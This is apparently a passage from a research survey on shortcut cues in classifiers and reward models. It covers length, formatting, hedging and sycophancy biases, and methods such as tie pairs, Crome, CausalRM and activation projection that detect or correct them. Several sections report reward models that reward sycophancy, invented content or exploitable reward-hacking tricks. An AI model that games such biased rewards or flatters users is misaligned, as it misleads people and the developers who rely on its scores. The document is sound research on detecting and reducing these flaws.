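Penalizing a model for giving an image and its edited copy different predictions can also make false accepts more harmful, because the penalty pushes the model to treat two different birds alike. With both cues covered and 10% false accepts, worst-group accuracy was 85.9% with this penalty and 96.9% without it.

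### Checking the edits

Automatic editors can make far more mistakes than these tolerances allow. InstructPix2Pix, an image editor that follows written instructions, redrew the main object in 75–81% of test edits on three datasets. Among the edits that a vision-language model checked and approved, 39–81% still had a redrawn object. A redrawn bird may still be the right kind of bird, so the share of wrong labels was probably lower. A second automatic check flagged 9–16% of the approved edits. When the object was protected from changes, no approved edit had a redrawn object, but many of those edits failed to change the cue.

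Developers can estimate the false-accept rate by inspecting a sample of approved edits. The procedure in *Peel, Don't Whack* checks 50 approved edits of each kind and discards that kind if the upper confidence limit on its error rate exceeds 15%. In the bird experiment, this check caught a deliberately faulty edit that swapped the bird but kept the label. Without the check, worst-group accuracy fell from 98.2% to 85.6%.

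A sample of 50 edits is too small for the strictest tolerances. Even if all 50 are correct, the true error rate could still be as high as 5.8% at 95% confidence. Showing that it is below 3% would require checking about 100 edits and finding no errors.

Checking that edits preserve the correct answer is especially important when a search chooses edits by how much they change the model's predictions. In the experiments on sentence pairs, one such search first chose rewrites that made the hypothesis wordier and later ones that added negation. According to a second model, these were the two kinds most likely to change the correct answer. An edit that changes the correct answer will often change the prediction too, so the search can wrongly flag a properly working model as using a shortcut.

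### When removing some cues is enough

Developers don't always have to cover every cue. Under the additive rule, the model is correct on every group if the core feature is stronger than all the uncovered cues combined. Covering the strongest cues first is most efficient.

Suppose the core feature is right 80% of the time and three cues agree with the label 95%, 88% and 60% of the time. The core strength is 1.4, and the cue strengths are 2.9, 2.0 and 0.4. With nothing covered, the worst group's margin is about −4.0. Covering the strongest cue raises it to −1.0, and covering the two strongest raises it to +1.0, so the weakest cue can stay uncovered.

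*Causally motivated multi-shortcut identification & removal* (Zheng and Makar, 2022) gives a different reason to leave some cues alone. Its example is a model that detects diabetic eye disease from retinal photographs, with records of many patient and camera attributes also available to developers. Camera quality and the patient's sex can affect the photograph directly. A diet high in sugar can cause the disease, but probably has no separate effect on how the retina looks.

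One proof shows that developers only need to break the correlation between the disease and the attributes that directly affect the image. With unlimited data, the best predictor then uses only the core feature. The proof assumes that the disease and these attributes produce the image, that neither causes the other, and that developers have recorded all the relevant attributes.

To find the relevant attributes, Zheng and Makar run two statistical tests. They first discard any attribute that has no association with the label once the other attributes are known. They then keep a remaining attribute only if the image contains information about it once the label and the other attributes are known. The second test works poorly on raw pixels, so before running it they train a network to predict the attributes from the image.

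In a version of Waterbirds with 12 recorded attributes, only the background and some small black patches affected the image. The method identified exactly those two in all ten runs. When the second test used raw pixels, the method found both in only one run.

Correcting for all 12 attributes produced less robust models than correcting for the two that mattered. One reason is that 12 yes-or-no attributes have 4,096 possible combinations, while two have four. With fewer combinations, each has more training examples, so the weights used to balance the data are more stable.

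### Penalties that suppress the wrong features

When developers know some of the core features but cannot name the cues, they can use *regularisation* to penalise the model's weights on everything except those core features. Hong, Papanikolaou and Parbhoo (2025), in *Do Regularization Methods for Shortcut Mitigation Work As Intended?*, show that this can suppress useful features or even strengthen a shortcut.

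Their linear models use known concepts, shortcuts and unknown concepts, which are core features that nobody has labelled. A pretrained network extracts the unknown concepts together with the shortcuts, so developers cannot tell them apart.

Regularisation worked in the synthetic tests when the shortcut was correlated only with known concepts. The model could get the same information from those concepts, whose weights carried little or no penalty.

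The penalty can push the model toward the shortcut when the shortcut is correlated with unknown concepts. Suppose the correct prediction is the sum of two unknown concepts, U₁ + U₂, and a shortcut S equals that sum in the training data. An L1 penalty, which adds up the absolute weights, is 2 if the model uses the two concepts and 1 if it uses S, so the model switches entirely to S. An L2 penalty, which adds up the squared weights, is lowest when each concept has a weight of 1/3 and S has a weight of 2/3.

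In Hong and colleagues' tests of this kind, L1, L2 and a method combining the two each increased the model's dependence on the shortcut. They also failed when the shortcut was a noisy copy of the label. The exception was causal effect regularisation, which penalises features more heavily when their estimated effect on the label is smaller. But the researchers supplied nearly correct estimates (0.001 for the shortcut and 1 for every other feature), and developers who had such estimates would already know which feature was the shortcut.

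Results on other datasets also depended on the correlations. A suitable penalty worked on handwritten digits whose colour was the shortcut. On a version of MNLI where negation was the shortcut, penalties strong enough to suppress it also harmed predictive performance. When the task was to predict how long patients would stay in intensive care, the shortcuts closely followed the outcome and were hard to suppress. In another synthetic test, regularisation no longer worked once the researchers replaced the linear model with a small neural network, even when the shortcut was correlated only with known concepts.

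## Can known biases be kept out of a reward model before it is trained?

Developers can apply most of the methods for classifiers to reward models too. But a reward model learns only from what differs between the two answers in a pair, so a nuisance cue in preference data is a difference between the answers. If both answers are 300 words long, the pair carries no information about length. If one is 400 words long, the cue is the extra 100 words.

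This makes some edits safer. When an editor adds a factual error to an answer and pairs the result with the original, the unedited features are the same in both answers, so they cancel out of the score difference in a model that adds up features. Classifiers trained on label-flipping edits don't have this cancellation, which is why they neglected unedited core features in Joshi and He's study.

The harder problem is that people may want some of the cue. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) examined 2,500 pairs of answers from Skywork, a dataset used to train many open reward models. When only one answer in a pair used a list, people chose that answer 65.5% of the time. In a separate test, where the answers differed little except in formatting, people favoured the structured version about as often as reward models did. A reward model that ignored structure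 completely would therefore disagree with people more.

### Balancing the pairs

The simplest correction for length bias is to drop or reweight pairs until the longer answer wins half the time. In *Selective Tie Learning*, Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026) describe two ways a model that adds up features can come to rely on a cue. Chosen answers may have more of the cue on average, or the difference in the cue may be correlated with the difference in quality. Balancing the pairs removes only the first of these causes. Both are properties of the distribution the pairs come from, so collecting more pairs from it doesn't help.

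A small example shows what the second can do. Suppose the chosen answer is 3 units better and 1 unit longer than the rejected one in half the pairs, and 1 unit better and 1 unit shorter in the other half. The longer answer then wins exactly half the time.

| Scoring rule | Score difference, first kind | Score difference, second kind | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality | 3 | 1 | 0.18 |
| Quality − length | 2 | 2 | 0.13 |

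The second rule has the lower loss, so training moves towards penalising length even though the data are balanced. That rule would reject an answer that is 1 unit better but 2 units longer.

Balancing has a mixed record. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) report in *ODIN* that earlier corrections to the training data, including length balancing, either made the reward model less accurate or left a sizeable correlation with length. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) describes a test in which balancing lowered overall accuracy and more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where people favoured the longer answer. The drop in overall accuracy is partly expected, because the test labels contain the same preference for length as the training labels. The failures on prompts that call for a long answer are stronger evidence of harm.

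Wang and colleagues retrained their reward model on reweighted pairs. Its accuracy on RM-Bench rose by 14.2 points when the incorrect answer had the more elaborate style, and fell by 14.0 points when the correct answer did. Much of that loss would be expected if the model had been getting answers right because of their style. The gap between the two cases shrank from 45 points to 17, and overall accuracy hardly changed. The weights came from errors on RM-Bench itself, so RewardBench 2 is a more independent check. Accuracy on that benchmark fell by 1.4 points.

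### Adding ties

A *tie* is a pair of equally good answers that differ only in the cue. It addresses both of the problems that Moya and colleagues describe, because it contains no difference in quality and neither answer wins. If d is the difference between the two scores, the loss on a tie is

−½ [log σ(d) + log σ(−d)].

The loss on a tie is lowest, at 0.69, when the two scores are equal, and rises to 1.13 when they differ by 2. A tie that the model already scores equally has no effect on training, so Moya and colleagues recommend choosing the ties with the largest score differences.

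They tested this on a small language model trained with *direct preference optimisation*, which trains the language model directly on the pairs, without a separate reward model. In one task, the model had to recommend one of two hotels. The right choice depended mainly on price, distance and star rating, but seven other details, such as the building's age, also predicted it in training and pointed to the wrong hotel in the test. Adding 500 selected ties gave 92.1% accuracy on the test, compared with 74.6% for 500 random ties. In a second task, where the cue was the number of emojis, accuracy was 68.4% with selected ties and 59.3% with random ones.

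The researchers could make these ties exact by swapping the seven details or deleting the emojis. Most cues in ordinary answers are harder to isolate, and the paper leaves open how to build reliable ties for them.

### Separating length from quality

ODIN was an early attempt to separate length from quality inside the model. Its reward model produces two scores, r_Q for quality and r_L for length, and training uses their sum to predict the preference. It minimises

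−log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)) + λ₁ (|ρ(r_Q, length)| − ρ(r_L, length)) + λ₂ |w_Q · w_L|,

where r = r_Q + r_L, ρ is the correlation across a batch of answers, and w_Q and w_L are the weights that produce the two scores. The second term pushes r_L to follow length and r_Q to have no correlation with it. The third pushes the two scores to use different internal features. Developers then discard r_L and keep r_Q.

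On a dataset of human conversations, the rank correlation between score and length was 0.01 for ODIN, compared with 0.42 for the standard model, while accuracy was only slightly lower (69.2% versus 70.1%). But ODIN was still much more accurate when people had chosen the longer answer (82.4%) than when they had chosen the shorter one (45.4%). The standard model's accuracies were 86.8% and 39.3%. People chose the longer answer in 66% of the test pairs, so these accuracies imply that the standard model preferred it in about 78% of pairs and ODIN in about 73%.

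The model chose longer answers more often than people did, even though the correlation between length and score was near zero. One likely reason is that Chen and colleagues calculate the correlation across answers to different prompts, whereas a preference compares two answers to the same prompt. Long answers may score no higher in general but still tend to score higher than shorter answers to the same prompt.

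Later methods vary the form of the penalty. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) fits a curve to the relation between length and reward, because a linear correction can miss part of it. In *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) describe a penalty based on maximum mean discrepancy, a measure of how far apart two distributions are. Developers can also use this penalty against sycophancy. All these methods require developers to name a cue and decide how much the reward may depend on it. For spoken English tests, Gao and colleagues set the target at the correlation between the cue and human scores. This target also makes more sense than zero for reward models, if the human preferences are trustworthy.

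### Teaching the model to reject the cue

Bharadwaj and colleagues studied length, structure, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. To measure how a reward model responds to one of these cues, they needed pairs of answers that differ in nothing else. A language model that adds jargon to an answer may also tidy its grammar or change its tone, so comparing the result with the original would mix several effects. They therefore rewrote each answer twice:

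1. A language model rewrites the answer to add the cue.
2. The model rewrites the result to take the cue out again.
3. The researchers compare the two rewrites and ignore the original.

Both versions then have the rewriter's habits, so the effects of those habits largely cancel out. The researchers made 100 such pairs for each cue and asked three people to judge each pair. Averaged over the five cues, the correlation between having more of the cue and being preferred was −0.12 for people and +0.36 for the reward models. The models' choices differed from the human majority's on 39.4% of pairs overall, with rates above 50% for jargon and vagueness but only about 15% for structure.

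To correct this, Bharadwaj and colleagues took training pairs in which neither answer had the cue and used a language model to add it to the rejected answer. They then fine-tuned the already trained reward models on a mix of these pairs and ordinary ones, so the method combines diagnosing a finished model with editing data. Average disagreement with people fell to 32.5%, and scores on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, hardly changed.

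The effect varied by cue. Disagreement fell by 22.8 points for vagueness, 17.1 for jargon and 3.4 for length, but rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for structure and from 40.6% to 44.4% for sycophancy. With only 100 test pairs per cue, the smaller changes may be partly noise. Bharadwaj and colleagues attribute the increases to overcorrection. Before fine-tuning, the models favoured structured answers as often as people did, and favoured sycophantic answers less often than people did.

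The edited pairs are likely to cause overcorrection because the cue is always in the rejected answer. The model therefore learns to penalize the cue, whereas a tie label would teach it to ignore the cue. *RewardExplainer* (2026) uses similar pairs and also checks that the chosen answer is still better in substance. This check prevents wrong labels, but the cue still appears only in rejected answers.

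### Editing quality instead of the cue

Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, avoid naming the cues at all. Their method, Crome, asks a language model what makes an answer good and edits those qualities:

1. The language model lists the attributes that should determine quality, such as factual accuracy and relevance.
2. It rewrites answers to make one attribute better or worse. The better version becomes the chosen answer in a new pair.
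3. The researchers attach existing pairs of answers to an unrelated question and label them as ties.
4. They keep the new pairs on which an ordinary reward model is wrong or unsure.
5. They train a reward model on the original and new pairs, using the ordinary preference loss plus the tie loss given above.

The third step needs no rewriting. Two answers about tax are equally useless to someone who asked how to bake bread, so they should tie even if one is longer or better formatted. But a model could fit these ties by giving all irrelevant answers the same score, and still favour longer answers among relevant ones.

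The table shows accuracy on RewardBench for reward models built on Gemma 2 9B. RRM is an earlier method that adds comparisons with answers to other prompts.

| Method | Average | Chat | Harder chat | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 79.1% | 97.3% | 58.9% | 69.3% | 91.2% |
| RRM | 83.5% | 97.2% | 69.2% | 73.1% | 94.4% |
| Crome | 85.5% | 96.3% | 65.8% | 84.1% | 95.7% |

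Crome's average score was 1.1 to 5.5 points higher than RRM's across three base models and two types of reward model. The gain came largely from safety, where Crome scored 6.5 to 12.4 points higher. On the harder chat comparisons, Crome scored lower than RRM in three of the six combinations.

reWordBench tests reliance on cues more directly by changing the wording or formatting of answers without changing their meaning. One version of Crome did better than the alternatives on 21 of 23 kinds of change. The researchers also tried ties made by rewriting the rejected answer until its content matched that of the chosen answer. These gave the best results on reWordBench, while ties made by placing answers under unrelated questions gave the best results on RewardBench. This fits the concern that ties between irrelevant answers only partly teach a model how to treat relevant ones.

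Crome depends on the language model correctly identifying what makes an answer good. Research on *rubrics*, lists of criteria for judging answers, gives reason to doubt that it can. In *RubricBench* (2026), the best method recovered only 53.8% of the criteria that human experts had written, even though it started from broad criteria supplied by people. In one case, a judge using model-written criteria penalised a correct refusal for "missing code" and rewarded an invented solution. *RubricRAG* (2026) found that the criteria a model wrote without examples were usually generic, and that showing it human-written criteria for similar questions improved them.

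The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes a test on 1,147 difficult comparisons in which replacing model-written criteria with human-written ones improved accuracy by 27% on average. The model-written criteria tended to be about format and length, and often left out whether a task was feasible or safe.

Crome probably still works with an incomplete list of attributes, because the original preference pairs remain in the training data and attributes that nobody edits cancel out of the edited pairs. A list that includes a nuisance cue is a more serious problem. If the language model counts "detailed formatting" as a quality, step 2 produces pairs that teach the shortcut. Crome's gains on safety show that its attributes were useful there despite these weaknesses. Its benefit also depended on the model used as the editor. When Srivastava and colleagues replaced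 Gemini 2.0 Flash with the weaker Gemma 3 27B, the average gain over RRM fell from 5.3 to 2.6 points.

The theory behind Crome also assumes idealised edits that change one attribute and leave the other causes of quality alone. Under this assumption, the error in estimating what determines quality grows only slowly with the number of nuisance cues. The proof also requires that editing a quality attribute never changes a cue. In practice, as the paper notes, making an answer clearer or more complete often changes its length.

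### Dividing the representation without naming a cue

Yang and colleagues' CausalRM, published in January 2026, changes the architecture instead of the data. It divides the model's internal representation of an answer into a part z_c, which should contain the causes of quality, and a part z_n, which should contain everything else. Only z_c feeds the reward. The training objective is

L_pref(z_c) + λ₁ K(z_c) + λ₂ K(z_n) + λ₃ L_rec(z_c, z_n) − λ₄ L_adv(z_n).

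L_pref is the usual preference loss. The K terms limit how much information each part can hold, and L_rec requires the two parts together to reproduce the original representation. L_adv is the loss of a second predictor, which predicts the preference from z_n. Training adjusts that predictor to lower L_adv and the rest of the network to raise it, which removes information about preferences from z_n.

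This objective can leave a length bias in z_c. If people in the training data usually preferred longer answers, length helps predict their preferences, so the adversarial term pushes length out of z_n. The preference loss does not keep length out of z_c, and only the limit on z_c's total information works against it. As with classifiers, the training labels alone cannot show which predictive features are nuisances.

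Even so, the method was more accurate on average than a standard reward model, at 72.3% compared with 70.6% on held-out dialogue preferences and 62.3% compared with 59.7% on other dialogue datasets. On mathematics, the average score it gave varied little with answer length, whereas the other models tended to give longer answers lower scores.

In another test, Yang and colleagues added the phrase "Sure, here is the response:" to the start of 80% of chosen and 20% of rejected training answers. In the test data, 30% of chosen and 30% of rejected answers had the phrase. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy each model lost compared with the same method trained on clean data.

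| Method | Same dataset | Other datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Standard reward model | 11.4 | 5.8 |
| GoalRM | 8.9 | 3.8 |
| InfoRM | 4.0 | 2.5 |
| CausalRM | 1.7 | 1.1 |

GoalRM trains the representation to separate good answers from bad ones. InfoRM limits the information in the representation but doesn't divide it. Since InfoRM avoided most of the standard model's loss, the limit on information may account for much of CausalRM's robustness too. A fixed phrase is also easier to discard than length, which is related to many real qualities of an answer.

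### When data curation reverses a bias

*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested whether recent reward models still give longer answers higher scores. For each school mathematics question, a language model wrote a short correct answer, an incorrect answer and a padded version of the correct one. The short correct answers averaged 171 words, the incorrect ones 184 and the padded ones 477. A reward model that scores answers on correctness should rank the correct answer above the incorrect one equally often, whether or not the correct answer is padded.

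All five models tested failed this requirement. An older one based on DeBERTa did better when the correct answer was padded. Several newer ones did worse, and sometimes scored a concise wrong answer above a long correct one. The developers of these newer models had curated the training data to remove a preference for verbosity.

The newer models include the Skywork-Reward-V2 series, whose developers selected 26 million preference pairs from a pool of 40 million. Wang and colleagues call these models state of the art on RM-Bench for robustness to length and formatting. But good results on a benchmark that tests for one direction of a bias don't rule out the opposite bias on other tasks.

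The overall correlation between score and length can also be misleading. On the varied answers in RewardBench 2, one of the models that penalised padding in mathematics had a correlation of 0.27 between score and length. A developer who saw only this figure might have tried to reduce the model's preference for length further.

Fein and colleagues did not train the same model with and without curation, so the link to curation is plausible but unproven. The balanced example above shows one way curation could have this effect. Padding may also make an answer worse, so a reward model could reasonably score a padded answer below its short version, but not below a wrong answer. Their remedy changes the trained model's internal activity without retraining it.

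### Biases that come from the base model

Cleaning the preference data can't remove every bias, because developers usually build a reward model from a language model that has already learned from a huge amount of other text. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) had ten leading reward models score every word or word fragment in their vocabularies as a possible answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?"

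Psychologists distinguish *agency* (words such as "freedom" and "success") from *communion* ("love" and "friendship"). Reward models built on Meta's Llama ranked agency words higher, and communion words lower, than those built on Google's Gemma. The original language models showed the same difference in the probabilities they assigned to these words, before any reward training.

To rule out differences in preference data, the researchers trained their own Llama and Gemma reward models on identical pairs with identical settings. With about 77,000 pairs from Skywork, the gap between them narrowed early in training, then stabilised about a third of the way through without closing. About 100,000 pairs from a different dataset removed most of it, but a gap between Qwen and the other two families remained. Another group trained reward models using a method designed to preserve the base model's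 ability to generate text, and a large gap between Llama and Gemma remained after more than 630,000 pairs.

Neither "freedom" nor "love" is a wrong answer, so a preference between them isn't a nuisance cue in the same sense as length. But both models were trained on the same comparisons and still ended up with different preferences. This may be because preference pairs only correct the features that differ between their answers, and few pairs contrast these two values. Christian and colleagues tested mainly one-word answers and two dimensions of value, so their results don't show how much of a reward model's bias towards length or formatting comes from its base model. Developers could measure this by training reward models from several base models on the same cleaned pairs and comparing how the cue affects their scores.

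## Can reward-model biases be found and corrected after training?

Biases can remain after developers clean the preference data, and many developers use a reward model that someone else trained. In both cases they have to work with the finished model. It returns only a number for each answer, so they first need to find out what raises that number.

### Testing the reasons for a score

*RewardExplainer* trains a language model, the explainer, to propose reasons why a reward model scored one answer above another. It tests each reason by editing both answers:

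1. The reward model scores two answers to the same prompt.
2. The explainer proposes a reason for the difference, such as "answers the question directly before giving context".
3. Another language model adds that behaviour to the lower-scoring answer and removes it from the higher-scoring one, changing as little else as possible.
4. The reward model scores the edited answers. The reason passes if the first score rises and the second falls.
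5. The explainer trains further on reasons that passed, paired with reasons that failed.

For the prompt "Why can cattle fly?", adding a plain denial to the start of a muddled answer raised its score from 0.3 to 3.0. Moving the denial to the end of a better answer lowered its score from 7.1 to 5.8. Both results supported the proposed explanation that the reward model favors answers that open with a denial.

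The table shows the share of proposed reasons that passed both tests, using 300 new pairs of answers for each reward model.

| Reward model | Reasons from a fixed list | GPT-4o | Explainer before step 5 | Explainer after step 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX | 21.1% | 35.6% | 32.3% | 48.4% |
| Skywork 1.7B | 23.1% | 35.0% | 27.1% | 41.4% |
| RM-Mistral | 19.2% | 38.1% | 38.0% | 42.9% |

Feedback from the reward model helped in every case, but more than half of the reasons still failed. Some reasons probably passed by luck. If an irrelevant edit were equally likely to raise or lower a score, a quarter of irrelevant reasons would pass both tests. The edits can also change more than the stated behaviour. In one example, the edit that added a clarifying question to an answer about waves also deleted an irrelevant question about the moon. The deletion may have caused part of the score's rise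 from −4.2 to −1.7.

A reason that passes is not necessarily a bias. RM-Mistral's recurring preferences included organising a process into ordered steps, which often makes an answer better. From 50 pairs, the researchers used language models to pick out six suspected biases:

- padding
- polished, formal wording
- repeating the user's own details
- mentioning loosely related topics
- assertive wording
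- precise figures for uncertainty

But the same reward model also seemed to favour plain answers without digressions, so the effect of padding may depend on the prompt.

The researchers then fine-tuned each reward model on pairs whose rejected answers contained the suspected biases. RM-Mistral's accuracy on a benchmark of reward-hacking tricks rose from 70.2% to 78.7%. Fine-tuning on the same amount of ordinary preference data raised it to 76.2%, so about 70% of the gain required no knowledge of the biases. The proportion was about 60% for the other two models.

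### Other automated searches

Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026), in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, had a language model propose candidate biases and refine them over repeated rounds. The search recovered known biases and found new ones. Skywork-V2-8B, a leading open reward model, often mistakenly favours answers with redundant spacing or invented content. Few developers would have listed redundant spacing as a cue to check. The paper also presents evidence that this evolutionary refinement works better than a flat search that only keeps the best candidates.

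In *BIASSCOPE*, Lai, Ou and colleagues (2026) searched for unknown biases in language models that judge pairs of answers. A stronger "teacher" model rewrites the wrong answer in each pair to add a known bias. When the judge then picks the wrong answer, it has to explain its choice, and the teacher reads the explanations and names new candidate biases. A candidate counts as valid if adding it to wrong answers in a separate test set raises the judge's error rate.

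The search found between 14 and 48 valid biases in each of seven judges. They included preferences for new or unusual information and for answers that exactly match the source text. Adding these biases raised the average error rate from 42.5% to 49.4%. Within the Qwen2.5 family, the number of biases fell from 48 in the smallest model to 19 in the largest.

These counts are probably too high because any rise in the error rate counts, and with about 600 test pairs the rate can move by a percentage point or two by chance. A stronger model's rewrite may also make a wrong answer more convincing in ways unrelated to the named bias. *Peel, Don't Whack* had a similar problem with image edits until it added placebos.

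Length may also explain much of the effect. On another benchmark, the rewrites raised one judge's error rate from 24.9% to 46.4%. Lai and colleagues then shortened the rewritten answers to about their original length by cutting off their ends, and the rate fell to 27.9%. A second judge's error rate rose from 34.7% to 54.7% with the rewrites and fell to 36.1% after the cuts. They emphasise that errors stayed above the starting level, but most of the increase disappeared. Cutting off the end of a wrong answer can also make it easier to reject, so this test doesn't settle how much of the effect came from length.

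Biases found in a small model can also affect larger ones. The researchers built a harder benchmark using ten biases found in the smallest Qwen2.5 model, and GPT-4o picked the wrong answer in 74.7% of the benchmark's pairs. However, the benchmark includes only pairs that another strong model misjudged in both orders, so it is unusually difficult for any judge.

### Patterns in RewardBench 2

Ravuru and Srivastava applied the first two steps of UNMASK to RewardBench 2. The first step searches for patterns that a short program can detect, and the second is a statistical test. They did not direct the search toward length, formatting or refusals.

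| Part of RewardBench 2 | Patterns associated with the preference |
|---|---|
| Focus | Nine of the top ten were structural, mainly the length and formatting of the rejected answer |
| Safety | Phrases that refuse a request, especially with an apology |
| Ties | Length |
| Mathematics | A teacherly opening |
| Factuality | Markdown headings |
| Precise instruction following | None of 95 candidates |

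They measured each association with an odds ratio. The ratio was 2 for length in the Ties part and 161 for apologetic refusals in the Safety part. If an answer without the pattern has a 50% chance of winning, a ratio of 2 would give an answer with the pattern a 67% chance, and a ratio of 161 would give it a 99% chance.

This search examined only the benchmark, so it found correlations that a reward model could exploit but did not test whether any model does. Some of the patterns may also be legitimate, since refusing is often the right response to a dangerous request. But a reward model that gave high scores to any apology could do well on the Safety part, so a good score there is weak evidence that the model detects dangerous requests.

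The empty result for precise instruction following could mean that the data contain no surface patterns, or that they contain patterns a short program cannot express.

### Removing a direction from the model's activity

Once developers have a named cue, they can try to correct the reward model without retraining it. For each answer, a reward model computes a list of numbers, the activation h. The last layer, or *reward head*, usually turns it into a score with a set of weights w and a constant b:

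r = w · h + b

Fein and colleagues remove the part of h associated with the cue:

1. Collect answers with and without the cue, such as padded and short versions of correct solutions.
2. Subtract the mean activation without the cue from the mean activation with it, and scale the difference to length 1. Call the result p.
3. For every new answer, replace h with h′ = h − α(p · h)p.

The strength α is usually 1, which removes the whole component along p. This operation is a *projection*.

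Suppose each activation vector has only two numbers. The mean is (5, 5) for padded answers and (2, 1) for short ones. The difference is (3, 4), which has length 5, so dividing by the length gives p = (0.6, 0.8). Let the reward head have weights w = (1, 0.5) and b = 0.

| Answer | Activation | Score | Activation after projection | Score after projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | (3, −1) | 2.5 | (2.4, −1.8) | 1.5 |
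| Same answer, padded | (6, 3) | 7.5 | (2.4, −1.8) | 1.5 |
| Better short answer | (5, −1) | 4.5 | (3.68, −2.76) | 2.3 |

For the padded answer, p · h is 0.6 × 6 + 0.8 × 3 = 6, so the projection subtracts 6p, or (3.6, 4.8). The padding no longer affects the score. But the projection also shrinks the better answer's lead over the ordinary short one from 2.0 to 0.8, because the direction that represents quality overlaps with p. The method works well only when this overlap is small.

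With a linear reward head, changing the activation is equivalent to changing the head's weights from w to w − (w · p)p. In the example, the new weights are (0.4, −0.3), and applying them to the original activations gives the same scores of 1.5, 1.5 and 2.3.

### Length, uncertainty and position

Fein and colleagues tested the projection on five reward models. They calculated the length direction from school mathematics answers, then measured the projection's effect on the varied answers in RewardBench 2. In the oldest model, based on DeBERTa, the rank correlation between score and length fell from 0.611 to 0.067. In Skywork-Llama-8B it rose slightly, from 0.267 to 0.305. A rise was intended for this model because it had scored padded answers lower in the mathematics test.

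Mean accuracy on RewardBench 2 was 70.1% without any correction. It stayed at 70.1% with the uncertainty correction and fell to 69.3% with the length correction, the position correction, or all three together. The researchers used a statistical test to rule out a loss of 5 points or more. That standard is lenient, since only about 5 points separate the top five models on the leaderboard, but the largest observed loss was only 0.8 points.

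*Uncertainty bias* is a preference for direct answers over hedged ones. All five models scored a wrong answer higher when it was stated directly than when it began with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think". When the correct answer had this opening, accuracy fell by 22.6% on average. The projection reduced the bias in every model. Afterwards, the models still favoured direct wording on questions where they ranked the plain answers correctly, but favoured hedged wording where they ranked them wrongly. This suggests that the models had useful information about their own reliability, which a general bias against hedging had hidden.

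The right strength depends on the model. In another test, the researchers added "low", "medium" or "high" confidence to correct answers. They measured the correlation between the confidence level each reward model preferred and whether that model could identify the correct answer. A higher correlation is better.

| Reward model | No projection | Half strength | Full strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 0.18 | 0.33 | 0.39 |
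| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 0.27 | 0.33 | 0.10 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.13 |
| DeBERTa | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.04 |

Correction at full strength helped both Qwen models but removed useful information from both Llama models, which had started with better correlations. Developers therefore need labelled examples to choose the strength, even though they don't need to retrain the reward model.

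*Position bias* here concerns the order of options within a single text, not the order of two answers. For example, a reward model may favour an answer that picks option D over one that picks option A. When the researchers moved the correct option between positions, they found differences of 2 to 28%. The DeBERTa model strongly favoured the last option. The projection significantly reduced the variation across positions in three of the five models.

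### Why sycophancy resists the projection

To test for sycophancy, Fein and colleagues added a suggested answer to the user's question. They used only questions that the reward model answered correctly without a suggestion. The table shows how often each model then gave the highest score to the suggested answer.

| Reward model | Agreed with a wrong suggestion | Agreed with a right suggestion |
|---|---|---|
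| DeBERTa | 63.3% | 60.2% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 58.3% | 99.6% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 43.1% | 84.0% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 30.8% | 89.3% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 23.7% | 95.9% |

The ideal figures are 0% and 100%. DeBERTa's 60.2% is odd because the model had already answered all of these questions correctly and the suggestion only confirmed its choice. Any suggestion, right or wrong, seems to disturb the model's scores.

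The projection could not reduce agreement with users who were wrong without also reducing agreement with users who were right or causing some other loss. This is the overlap problem from the worked example: if a model represents "agrees with the user" and "is correct" in similar directions, removing one removes part of the other. Gupta and colleagues got a similar result when they trained chatbots to ignore users' suggestions, so the difficulty isn't specific to this method.

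The researchers also found that reward models favour or penalise the writing styles of particular language models. The correlations were only about 0.1 on average, though some reached 0.2 to 0.4. They argue that a single direction cannot remove this bias, because style is entangled with content and its effect varies between prompts.

### Three other ways to edit a reward model

Three other methods change different parts of the trained model. *SteerRM* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) switches off internal features that respond to formatting. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida, 2026) holds individual neurons at fixed values. *BIASREDUCER* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) changes the weights of the reward head.

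The table compares them mainly on RM-Bench, where the incorrect answer has the more elaborate style in the Hard part, the correct answer does in the Easy part, and the styles match in the Normal part.

| Method | What it edits | Cues that developers name | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues | Ten features in the early layers | Markdown formatting, with a smaller test on politeness | Hard +7.3, Normal −1.0, Easy −5.1 (average of six models) |
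| Shinoda and colleagues | Less than 2% of neurons | Length, paragraphs, words shared with the prompt, exclamation marks, bold text | Hard +1.9, Easy −0.5 (GRM); Hard −0.8, Easy +0.5 (FsfairX) |
| Liu and colleagues | Weights of the reward head | A list that includes length, formatting, confidence, sycophancy and emojis | Hard +8.3 (average of five models) |

These figures come from different reward models, so they can't be used to rank the methods. They also measure accuracy on fixed pairs, which is an easier test than optimising a policy against the corrected score.

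**Features.** A *sparse autoencoder* is a separate network that rewrites a model's activity as a large set of features, few of which are active at once. Many of these features have a recognisable meaning, such as "this text contains bold markers". Sun and colleagues wrote 500 answers in both Markdown and plain text. They selected the ten features that responded most strongly and consistently to the formatting, set them to zero, and converted the result back into the model's activity. Much of the loss on Easy pairs would be expected, because formatting had been helping the models there.

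Sun and colleagues compared this method with subtracting the mean difference between formatted and plain activity at each layer. The subtraction lowered overall accuracy to between 48% and 60%. On one Skywork model, accuracy rose from 47% to 82% on Hard pairs but fell from 89% to 21% on Easy ones, so the bias had reversed. They conclude that effective correction requires sparse features.

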